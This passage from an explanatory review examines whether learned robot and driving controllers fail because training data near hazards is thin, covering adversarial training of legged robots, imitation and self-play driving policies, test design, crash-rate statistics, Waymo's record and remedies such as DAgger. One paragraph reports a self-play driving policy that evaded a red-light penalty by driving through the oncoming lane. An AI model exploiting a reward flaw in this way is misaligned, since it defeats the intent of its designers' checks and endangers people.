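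The repair barely changed how accurately the robot followed speed commands. Across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average error changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 m/s. The real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance under the original policy, though the paper gives no success rates for these tests.

Physical limits can't explain the original fall, because the same body later withstood larger errors. Sensor error triggered the fall, but the sensors hadn't changed either. The robot most likely fell because its policy had had little training on this kind of sequence.

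The comparison lacks a policy that received the same extra training with only random disturbances, so some of the gain could come from longer training. In another experiment that addresses this objection, Shi and colleagues trained the simple policy with random pushes only from the front or back, within 45 degrees of the robot's long axis. The policy was weak against pushes from the sides, and an adversary soon toppled it by pushing from one side. After training against that adversary, the policy was stronger on that side but still weak on the other. A second adversary found the remaining weakness, and a second round of training reduced it.

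A four-legged robot is nearly symmetrical, so it has about as much room to recover on its left as on its right. Longer training should also have helped on both sides. The difference between the sides must therefore come from what the policy was trained on. This is some of the clearest evidence that gaps in the data cause falls. However, the gap was in the direction of the pushes, not specifically in states near a fall.

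Even if a new adversary fails against the repaired policy, a successful attack may still exist, and Shi and colleagues don't guarantee otherwise. They also warn that the policy can become over-cautious if too many of the simulated robots are exposed to the adversary.

### Attacks on a humanoid

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured this over-caution in simulated Unitree G1 humanoids. One adversary disturbed the robot at every step. Another received a fixed penalty for each step on which it interfered, so it learned to attack only when it would do the most damage.

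Policies trained against the constant adversary became worse at undisturbed walking as the attacks grew stronger, and eventually did worse than a policy trained with random disturbances. Training against the selective adversary did less harm. Zhang and colleagues explain that constant attacks fill the training data with disturbances in states where the robot is stable anyway, which makes the policy cautious everywhere. But if the penalty for interfering is too high, the adversary hardly attacks and the policy learns little from it.

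The selective adversary's choices also show where a policy is weak. It attacked least on flat ground and more often as the terrain became harder. In one run detailed in the paper, it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then attacked briefly as the robot started climbing stairs, and the robot fell.

Training with random disturbances again gave little protection against attack. A policy trained this way succeeded in 94.4% of simulated runs with random disturbances and in none under attack. A policy trained against the selective adversary succeeded in 97.4% of runs with random disturbances and 95.7% under attack. Both kinds of training used the same types of disturbance with the same maximum sizes, so the difference must come from how the disturbances were timed and combined.

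The improvement carried over to a real robot with nobody attacking it. Zhang and colleagues tested both policies 20 times on each of five surfaces:

| Surface | Success after training with random disturbances | Success after training against the selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

In total, the first policy failed in 36 of 100 trials and the second in 10. Many of the first policy's falls happened where two pieces of terrain met, forming thin ridges that the robot's laser-based map often missed. The second policy crossed these ridges although its map was no better, so it had apparently learned to walk in a way that tolerates an unseen ridge.

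### Feet near edges

On stepping stones and beams, a robot needs no adversary to get into trouble, because every step lands close to an edge. Recent policies address this mainly through the reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *START*, trained a four-legged robot with a penalty for each foot that stands near an edge. The penalty is 1.5 for a foot within 2.5 cm of the edge, 0.5 for one between 2.5 and 5 cm away, and zero beyond that. They tested the real robot five times on each of four obstacles:

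| Obstacle | Successes with the edge penalty | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Balance beam, 20 cm wide | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Stepping beams | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gap, 70 cm wide | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Each obstacle had only five trials, but the totals of 19 and 7 successes out of 20 are too far apart to be luck. The change was in the reward, as with the overhang penalty in *PointWalker*, so the falls without that change aren't evidence of thin training data.

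A penalty of this kind is applied only once the foot is on the ground, too late to correct the step. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second network to predict where a humanoid's moving foot will land. The network outputs a probability distribution because the exact spot is uncertain. The simulator places a patch the size of the sole over the likely landing points and calculates how much of it would have no ground beneath it. The reward falls as the unsupported share grows, so the policy gets feedback throughout the swing. When the researchers kept the check at touchdown but removed the prediction, the feet landed closer to edges and the policy completed fewer difficult simulated courses.

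With the prediction, the simulated robot nearly always succeeded on stairs that left its 22 cm foot a margin of only 3 cm. So a small margin for error doesn't have to cause frequent falls if the policy has practised with it.

Heyrman and colleagues also predict landing points, but use them to limit the policy's terrain input to the areas around the next two footholds. A network estimates these footholds from the robot's movement and command. Its training data included states from just before a fall, as long as the robot still completed the predicted steps, so that the predictions would also work for an unsteady robot. In simulation, the robot fell in 3.3% of attempts on the types of terrain used in training and in 5.2% on new types. With a policy that processed the whole map through a standard image network, it fell in 5.4% and 13.3% of attempts, respectively. Both policies had trained on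 the same terrain, so how a policy processes its surroundings strongly affects how well it copes with gaps in its training data.

### When the robot can't see the edge

A policy also needs an estimate of where the edge is. A front-mounted camera doesn't capture the ground under the robot's feet, so a network has to reconstruct it from earlier images. In *START*, removing this network's memory reduced successes on the four real obstacles from 19 of 20 to 5 of 20, a larger drop than removing the edge penalty caused.

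In *SOLO*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found that common reconstruction networks blur sharp edges. They built a network that estimates the height of each map cell separately and compared it with two earlier designs, keeping the training terrain, the amount of training and the rest of the method the same. On simulated stepping stones at the highest difficulty, the average height error was 5.9 cm with the new network and 12.8 and 14.8 cm with the older ones. The robot crossed the stones in 96% of attempts with the new network, and in 0% and 3% with the older ones. Neither a lack of practice on the stones nor the robot's physical limits can explain those failures.

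Walking robots still need practice on difficult terrain, even with better maps. *DELTA* (Park, Jung and Hwangbo, 2026) compared several ways for a four-legged robot to process its map. Every policy trained on stepping stones of normal size had a success rate near zero on stones half as wide. The researchers then replaced the normal stones in training with the small ones and trained for the same number of updates. Success on the small stones rose to between 66% and 96%, depending on the map's resolution and the network that processed it.

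Almost nothing but the data changed. The robot, the reward and the test stayed the same, so lack of room can't explain the initial failures. The remaining gap between 66% and 96% reflects how well the policy could detect the small stones.

Practice mattered less in another test, in which the robot had to cross courses that combined several kinds of terrain. No policy had seen these combinations in training. An established design, which considers every cell of the map, succeeded in 26% of attempts, while the new one, which samples a few relevant patches, succeeded in 97%. The two had been equally good on the individual terrains from training. The older design tended to fail where one type of terrain gave way to another. The new one did not fail often at these transitions, although its training data there was equally thin.

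### Obstacles near the limit of what a robot can do

Success also falls as obstacles get larger, sometimes steeply. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) tested a simulated robot 30 times on each combination of movement and terrain. Its results for running are below, along with those from *SSR*, which tested a real humanoid 20 times on each obstacle.

| Robot and task | Obstacle size | Success |
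|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, running over steps | 5 cm | 87% |
| | 10 cm | 73% |
| | 15 cm | 30% |
| Real humanoid, crossing a gap | 80 cm | 95% |
| | 90 cm | 85% |
| Real humanoid, climbing a platform | 40 cm | 100% |
| | 45 cm | 95% |

The 90 cm gap and the 45 cm platform were larger than any in the humanoid's training. It may have failed more often on them because it lacked practice or because they were near the limit of what its legs could do, and with 20 trials each, the differences could also be chance. The simulated robot could manage the steps at walking speed, where it succeeded in at least 97% of attempts. Running leaves it less time to correct a bad landing, and success rates alone can't show whether it failed for that reason or because it lacked practice at running over tall steps.

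Controllers that use no training data can also fail under attack. Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot whose controller plans its movements from equations of motion. They limited the false commands and orientation errors as they had for the competition policy. Thin training data can't have caused that fall, so some of the weakness that an adversary finds in a learned policy may be common to any controller that relies on a faulty sensor.

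In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) searched for fixed errors in joint strength that would disrupt two simulated robots. Errors of 30% or more sharply reduced the reward of a four-legged "ant", while errors of up to 50% had no visible effect on a two-legged humanoid. Otomo and colleagues suggest that the humanoid fell so often during training that it learned how not to fall, whereas the ant was stable from the start. That would support the explanation that controllers fail where training data is thin. But they also suggest that joint errors have fewer ways to affect a two-legged robot's walking because it has fewer feet on the ground, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

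### Worst cases and ordinary use

An adversary can show that a fall is possible within certain limits, but not how often one will happen. Uesato and colleagues could estimate an overall failure rate from their search because they knew how likely each starting pose was. But nobody knows how often a real robot's errors follow the sequence an adversary would choose.

Such a sequence would be extremely rare if sensor errors were independent of the robot's movement, but orientation errors grow when the robot slips or something pushes it, which is also when they are most dangerous. The risk in ordinary use is therefore probably higher than random tests suggest, though far below the adversary's success rate. The attacks also appear useful in practice, since training against them prevented most of the falls that otherwise occurred on real slopes and stairs without any attacker.

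Fall rates from everyday work would be more conclusive, but published evidence from outside the laboratory consists largely of single successful walks. The humanoid in *SSR* covered 1.3 km of an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep, and the one in *SOLO* walked 1.5 km outdoors without a reset or physical help. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) work at the robot maker ANYbotics and tested their method on production walking systems. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, they warn that rare but serious failures can persist even when average performance is high.

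One long walk without a fall can't rule out such failures. A robot that falls once every 500 metres on average still has about a 5% chance of completing 1.5 km without a fall. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls less than once every 10 km, testers would have to walk it about 30 km without a fall, on the kind of ground where it will work.

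## Driving in simulation, in logged data and on public roads

Driverless cars have travelled much further than walking robots, and researchers have sorted recorded traffic by how dangerous it is. They can therefore compare a driving policy's error rates in ordinary and dangerous situations. Early tests mostly used policies that copy human drivers.

### Copying a careful driver

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to drive in CARLA, a simulator of town traffic. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It learned to copy a scripted driver that was given the position of every car and pedestrian. This driver slowed down for any pedestrian less than 15 m ahead, stopped for any within 5 m, and never overtook, so its recordings probably contain few close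 calls.

The trained policy then had to reach a series of destinations in time and without a serious collision:

| Traffic | Success in the training town and weather | Success in a new town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Moderate | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

Dense traffic did far more harm than an unfamiliar town, but it also brought more encounters with other road users, so each encounter wasn't necessarily riskier. A policy that crashed in 3% of its encounters would complete about 83% of trips with six encounters and 43% of trips with 28.

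The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Most of the extra hours repeated ordinary driving, in which a stopped car nearly always stays stopped a moment later. This reinforced a misleading pattern, and the policy learned to stay still whenever its speed was zero. The share of attempts that failed because the car never set off again grew with the amount of data. Unrepresentative data can therefore also cause failures far from any hazard.

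Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that the policy reacted better to models and colours of car that were common in its training data. They give no figures. The colour of the car ahead doesn't affect how much room there is to brake, so the difference must come from the training data.

### Failure rates by difficulty

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) split more than 100,000 miles of real driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and sorted them by difficulty. They measured difficulty with a separate network that estimated how likely one of Waymo's planning programs was to crash or nearly crash in each segment. They then tested policies on these segments in simulation, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A policy failed if it hit something or left the road.

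| Training method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, hardest 50% | Failures, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All (6.4 million) | 9.74% | 6.72% | 5.14% | 4.35% |
| Imitation | Hardest 10% (400,000) | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% |
| Imitation | Hardest 1% (40,000) | 7.66% | 7.84% | 6.63% | 6.85% |
| Imitation and reward | All | 3.72% | 2.88% | 2.64% | 3.35% |
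| Imitation and reward | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% |

The policy in the first row failed nearly twice as often in the hardest 1% of segments as in the hardest half. Either explanation would predict this, because the segments ranked as hardest are those in which another program had trouble.

The second row is more informative because it reports the driving experiment here that comes closest to varying only the share of dangerous situations. The algorithm and the test stayed the same, but the policy trained only on the hardest tenth of segments. Its failures in the hardest 1% fell by about 40%, although it had only a sixteenth as much data. The test scenes left it as much room as before, so the improvement must come from the change in training data.

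The same row also contains evidence for lack of room. Four fifths of the segments in the hardest half were easier than anything this policy had trained on, yet it failed less often on that half than on the hardest 1%, which its training data did cover. This suggests that the hardest scenes are intrinsically difficult as well as rare. Lu and colleagues use difficulty as a stand-in for rarity and don't measure how often each kind of scene occurs. The last column is not strictly comparable with the others because its test segments come from a different set of recordings.

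In the last two rows, the policy also practised in simulation and was penalised for coming within 1 m of another vehicle or the edge of the road. With all the data, the failure rate in the hardest 1% of segments fell from 9.74% to 3.72%. Practice alone probably explains only part of this drop, because another method that practised in simulation but only imitated drivers still failed in 7.28% of those segments.

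A review of 40 failures from each of these two methods supports this reading. Sideways scrapes and departures from the road made up 24 of the 40 failures without the penalty and 10 of the 40 with it. Lu and colleagues suggest that pure imitation is insensitive to small collisions because it has no explicit penalty for them. A car that passes 5 cm too close to a parked van can hit it while still copying the driver almost perfectly.

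### Why matching recorded driving hides errors

The easiest way to test a driving policy is to run it on recorded situations and compare its choices with the human driver's. This is an *open-loop* test, because the policy's choices don't affect its later inputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy controls the car, so its choices affect the situations it faces next.

Suppose a recorded car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives off. With ten recorded moments per second, a policy that always stays still when stopped matches the driver in 299 of 300 moments. The recording continues after the policy's one mistake, so its next input shows a moving car again. The policy therefore scores 99.7% in an open-loop test, even though it would never leave the light if it controlled the car.

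An open-loop test can miss small steering errors in the same way. Suppose a policy drifts 1 cm to the right every tenth of a second without correcting. The test returns the car to the driver's position each time, so it never records an error above 1 cm. When the policy is in control, a car with 80 cm between it and the lane line on each side crosses the line after eight seconds. A policy that sways by 5 cm and always steers back would score worse in the open-loop test but stay in its lane.

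Lu and colleagues' test is partly closed-loop, because their policy controls its own car but the other cars can't react to it. In 15 of the 40 failures they reviewed for the policy trained with a penalty, another car followed its recording into the policy's car. Such a test can therefore also exaggerate a policy's failure rate.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the type of test changes which policy looks better. The researchers compared a planner that imitates human drivers with one that learned by *self-play*, driving among copies of itself in a simulator. The self-play planner used only camera images and learned from a teacher program that had the exact position of everything. While the planner drove, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken in each situation the planner reached. The researchers then adapted the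 planner to real camera images.

On the first stage of NAVSIM-v2, a test built from real recordings, the imitation planner scored 80.9 and the self-play planner 77.8. The second stage starts the car from displaced positions that human drivers seldom reach, and there the self-play planner did better, scoring 63.5 to the imitation planner's 59.4. A simpler pair of planners showed the same reversal. Learning from human recordings seems to work well until the car is in a position where a human driver would not have put it.

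### Imitation planners in 2026

Rowe and colleagues also tested both planners in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets from images. Its score combines progress and safety, and higher is better:

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 |

The imitation planner still loses more than half its score between the easy and medium scenes. Self-play prevents much of that loss, so a better-trained policy must be able to do well on the medium scenes. On the hard scenes, self-play makes almost no difference, which could mean that those scenes leave little room for error or that both planners misread the images.

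The imitation planner scored better in the extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, because it drove fast enough to escape them. The self-play planner gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole test, the average collision speed was 5.3 m/s for the imitation planner and 1.9 m/s for the self-play planner. A collision at the higher speed releases about seven times as much energy, so the imitation planner's better score in the extreme scenes doesn't make it the safer planner.

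Rowe and colleagues also compared ways of training the planner, keeping the network and simulator the same. The average HUGSIM score was 18.6 with imitation, 30.1 with practice among recorded traffic and corrections from the teacher, and 33.2 with practice among copies of itself. In their own simulator, the imitation planner stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the self-play planner continued to improve. They attribute the plateau to the imitation planner never training on situations that result from its own driving.

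In another test, both planners started from the same position near the edge of a road. The imitation planner steered too little and drifted off, while the self-play planner slowed down and returned to its lane. Few other experiments compare policies from an identical near-hazard state, but this one is a single illustrated example without a success rate.

### Tests on rare situations

Ordinary recordings contain few unusual events, so Waymo has published a dataset of them. *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. If this figure refers to driving time, finding 12 hours of them means searching at least 40,000 hours of recordings. *HERMES* (2026), which describes a driving system that uses the dataset, lists examples such as hidden road users and drivers who behave strangely. It also reports that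 only 2,037 of the segments are for training, so a developer who relied on this dataset alone would have about six hours of training data.

Waymo's researchers argue that existing open-loop scores handle these situations badly. Several responses to a swerving cyclist may be equally safe, but if the score measures distance from what the driver did, only one of them scores well. The researchers instead score a planned path by the preferences of human raters. This allows for several good answers, but the test is still open-loop, so a policy that plans well at first and then fails to correct a small error can still score well.

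Rare situations also don't always occur near hazards. A person in a dinosaur costume on the pavement is an unusual sight but harmless. Some dangerous situations, such as a car braking sharply on a busy road, are common. A low score on such a dataset would be evidence that policies handle unfamiliar scenes badly, but it wouldn't show that they fail most near hazards.

### Learning to drive without human data

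Self-play can create dangerous situations that recordings lack. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple trained a policy on 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years, of simulated driving without any human examples. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

The same network controls every road user in the Gigaflow simulator, but they have different priorities because the simulator randomly sets the penalty each one receives for crashing or running a red light. Some drive cautiously, and a few will drive against traffic. When the network controls a car, it isn't given the other road users' settings, so it has to learn to cope with reckless drivers.

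Even here, ordinary traffic dominated the data as the policy improved, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the samples, those where the action turned out about as well as the critic predicted. This resembles the filter in Liu and Feng's theorem about the curse of rarity, but it discards samples the policy can no longer learn from, whether or not they are safety-critical. Ordinary driving therefore stays in the data for as long as the policy is still learning from it.

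In one of their experiments, an obstacle blocked all but one lane of a highway, and every car had to merge into the gap. After a billion steps of training, only the cars on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes got through too, and after 100 billion, every car did reliably. The gap was no wider at the end, so the early failures came from too little training. However, the extra training gave the policy more practice of every kind, not only near obstacles.

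The finished policy also did well among recorded human traffic, colliding in 187 of 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged only five, about one in every 8,800 scenarios, to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. No policy could have prevented most of the others, in which the car started in a collision or another simulated car drove into it.

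In a longer test, with every car set to drive safely, the policy covered more than 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is biased in the policy's favour because the policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly and shared the road only with copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave in ways that human drivers can't anticipate.

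A smaller attempt at the same approach was less successful. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their better policy trained on 57 years of simulated driving and used a network a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. It collided in 2.2% of the Waymo scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

About 45% of the 56 failures examined were due to too little space at the side of the car. In 18% of all the failures, the car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it. In 14%, it turned away so sharply that its rear end hit the edge, and in 13% it left too little room when passing another vehicle. The policy lost reward for touching the edge but not specifically for being close to it.

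A larger penalty for touching the edge would probably not have prevented these failures. Each simulated car trained with a penalty setting between 0 and 1, and raising the setting above 0.25 did not change how often cars left the road. The cars with high penalties presumably lacked the skill to stay on it. More practice might provide that skill, as it did in the Gigaflow merging test, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

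Other failures came from a flaw in the simulator's penalties, not from thin data or lack of room. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers reviewed in CARLA.

### How many miles prove a crash rate

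Simulated results don't establish how safe a car is on real roads, but establishing it by driving takes a great many miles. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/r miles without a crash.

| Event | Approximate human rate | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
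|---|---|---|
| Crash in San Francisco | 1 per 15,400 miles | 46,000 |
| Police-reported crash, US average | 1 per 515,000 miles | 1.5 million |
| Death, US average | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite the first two human rates, which are converted to miles here. One death during the test would raise the distance in the last row to about 474 million miles.

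Showing an improvement takes even longer. Suppose a fleet is truly 20% safer than human drivers. Over a distance in which humans would cause H deaths, the fleet would cause 0.8H on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.8H). For 95% confidence, the difference of 0.2H has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, so H has to be at least about 54. Humans cause that many deaths in about 5.4 billion miles, and even over that distance the observed difference would fall below the threshold about half the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 22 million miles a year, so they would need almost 250 years.

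Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Paddock said in a GlobalSpec article that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety mailing list, objects that this calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the post argues that test miles should add to the confidence those precautions justify. The objection is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends heavily on how much confidence the precautions deserve. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

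The problem is worse for near-hazard states, because only miles driven in those states count as evidence. If a situation makes up 0.03% of driving, a fleet has to cover about 33 million miles to collect 10,000 miles of it. A fleet can therefore have an excellent overall record and still provide almost no evidence about its safety in that situation.

### Waymo's road record

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to support firm conclusions about injuries. Across more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

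The 82% reduction in injury crashes is too large to be chance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 1,026 for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Random variation in a count of 185 is roughly plus or minus 27, which would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%. The record on deaths is much less conclusive, because human drivers would cause only about three over the same distance.

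An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort for driverless cars than for human drivers. The choice of which crashes and roads to compare is therefore a more serious source of error than chance.

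Another difficulty, according to Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, in Sataua's article, is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by earlier versions of its cars. An update that fixes one weakness could introduce another, which would take a long time to show up in the accumulated record.

The record is strong evidence that learned controllers are not generally unsafe on the road, but much weaker evidence about whether they do worse in rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through unusual roadworks, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Those miles would add only about 1% to its total crashes, too little to notice in the overall figures.

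### Cars in a closed lane

In November 2026, a weakness of this kind halted Waymo's freeway service. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

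Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective measures, but the department said cars continued to enter construction zones afterwards. Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. To have the new restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Thin training data could explain these incidents, since construction closures are uncommon and vary in layout, but the incidents don't establish it as the cause. A car might enter a closure because its network had seen too few similar ones, its sensors missed the cones, its map showed the lane as open, or its program recognised the closure but planned badly. In the walking experiments, too, a robot's failure to see an edge could look to an observer like poor footwork.

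Neither the department's order nor Waymo's public response, as news outlets reported them, describes what the training data contained. Incident reports seldom do, so any statement about the role of the data is an inference. The corrective measures after May don't establish its role either. If they included more training on closures, the repeated failures would suggest that the amount of data wasn't the main problem, or that the new data didn't resemble the closures the cars later encountered. If they changed only maps or operating rules, the failures would provide little evidence about the data.

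The reports also omit how many closures the cars passed correctly. Three cars entering a closure would be a serious failure of the policy if only 30 had reached one, but if 30,000 had, the failure rate would be one in 10,000, which might or might not be worse than that of human drivers. Without the number of correct passes, nobody outside the company can calculate the risk each time a car reaches a closure or compare it with the risk on open road.

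To identify the cause, investigators would need the recordings from before each incident, the number of similar closures in the training data, and the results of rerunning the incident in simulation after retraining. A developer could do such a rerun privately, but no public account of these incidents describes one.

### Whether cars drive close to their limits

Part of the original claim is that training for performance pushes a policy toward the limits of what is safe. Self-play gives some support for this in driving. Sisask and colleagues found in their early experiments that cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator had no limit on tyre grip. They had to add realistic grip to prevent this.

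For passengers' comfort, they also penalised any acceleration above 3 m/s², including in corners, which keeps a policy much further from the limit of the tyres' grip. On a curve with a radius of 20 m, the penalty starts at 28 km/h, while even the tyres with the least grip in their simulator would hold up to about 42 km/h.

Commercial systems can add safety checks. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a system in which a learned planner proposes several paths and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck commits to one. The penalty that Lu and colleagues applied within 1 m of another vehicle has a similar purpose but acts during training. These measures don't prove that a particular car keeps well away from hazards, but they make it less likely than in a racing simulator that the controller will be steadily pushed toward the physical limit.

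A car can be near a hazard while far from its physical limit, because ordinary traffic passes close to other vehicles and people. A car that passes a parked van at 50 km/h with a metre to spare is far from the limit of its grip, but it travels 14 m in the second after a door opens. Somebody else's action created this near-hazard state without the driver choosing it.

Road vehicles can therefore meet the second half of the claim without the first. A cautious policy seldom creates danger, so its own driving gives it little practice with danger, but other road users can still put it at risk. The Waymo closures also don't fit the pattern of a policy that drives ever closer to a known limit to gain reward. The regulator's conditions for lifting the ban concern whether the cars can detect and respond to a boundary set up by roadworkers.

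## Training on more data from near hazards

If thin data causes failures near hazards, adding the right data should remove them. Remedies that add such data therefore test the claim, although many also change the reward or the algorithm. One of the oldest remedies was designed for policies that imitate an expert, whose demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

### Asking the expert about the policy's mistakes

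Ross and colleagues introduced this remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in the same paper as their bound for experts who can recover. It works as follows:

1. Record an expert performing the task, and train a policy to copy it.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
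4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

If a driving policy drifts toward the kerb, for example, the first round records the car 10 cm from the kerb, where the expert never drove. The expert says to steer back, and the next policy learns to do so.

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies makes few errors in the states it visits itself, provided that some policy of the chosen kind can match the expert's answers across all the collected data.

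"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. With plain imitation, recording more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell after 15 rounds. Both methods used the same track, so a lack of room on it can't explain the difference.

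In a second game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The plain imitator often got stuck right up against one, where it had no example to copy. The data collected in DAgger's later rounds included that position. Being stuck is harmless, so this gap in the data had nothing to do with a hazard.

DAgger's main drawback is that the policy has to make its mistakes before the expert can correct them, which is fine in a game but not on a real cliff road. People also find it hard to name the right steering angle for a car they aren't controlling. And once a crash is unavoidable, the expert has no good action to recommend.

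### Shifting recorded drives off course

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at Waymo, avoided these problems in *ChauffeurNet* by creating artificial mistakes. They found that copying 30 million examples of human driving was not enough, so they altered some recordings by moving the car away from its actual position and fitting a smooth path back to the original route. This gave the network examples of returning to the lane without any driver having to leave it.

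If the altered recordings include cars displaced by up to 50 cm, a policy that drifts by 1 cm every tenth of a second takes five seconds to reach that displacement. On the way, it passes through many positions from which it was trained to return. Without the altered recordings, none of those positions would be in its training data.

Some of the altered paths hit another car or left the road, so the researchers also added penalties for these events. The penalties depend on the altered data, because a recording of good driving contains nothing to penalise. It is therefore difficult to credit the improvement to the data alone.

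The method covers only the displacements its designers choose. The other cars in the altered recording also don't react to the displacement, whereas a real driver might brake or sound the horn at a car drifting out of its lane.

### Handing over before a crash

A more recent method collects corrections without waiting for a failure. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) let an expert take over when the predicted risk becomes too high. The expert can be a person, a rule-based program or a separately trained policy. The takeover protects the car, and the recording is used to train the driving policy.

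Several networks predict what will happen over the next few steps. The program uses their predictions to calculate a *fear* score, a weighted average of the predicted chance of a violation and the uncertainty of the predictions. Unlike the fear model in Adventure Seeker, this score can trigger a transfer of control as well as discourage risky actions. A *curiosity* score measures the error in the networks' last prediction. As curiosity rises, a lower fear score is enough to trigger a takeover.

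Suppose the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.6. On a familiar road it stays near 0.6, so the policy keeps control when the fear is 0.4. On a road where the predictions keep failing, the threshold drops toward 0.2, and the expert takes over at that same fear.

Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations on new simulated routes, in Waymo recordings, with hidden pedestrians in a simulator, and on a small real robot. They also argue that more data alone doesn't necessarily make a policy's worst cases safer. But their method also adds a penalty for fear to the training objective, so the results don't show the effect of the takeover data alone.

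The takeovers also depend on a prediction of risk, which may be poor where data is thin. The uncertainty term is meant to compensate, but it averages the spread that each network predicts for its own answer, so it stays low when two networks are confident but contradict each other. Such cases are likely in states that the data doesn't cover, and measuring the networks' disagreement would catch them.

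### Removing uneventful driving

Developers can also make near-hazard states a larger share of the data by discarding the other states. Feng, Sun and colleagues developed this method, called *dense learning*, for testing self-driving cars (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). It uses the kind of filter that Liu and Feng's theorem on the curse of rarity describes.

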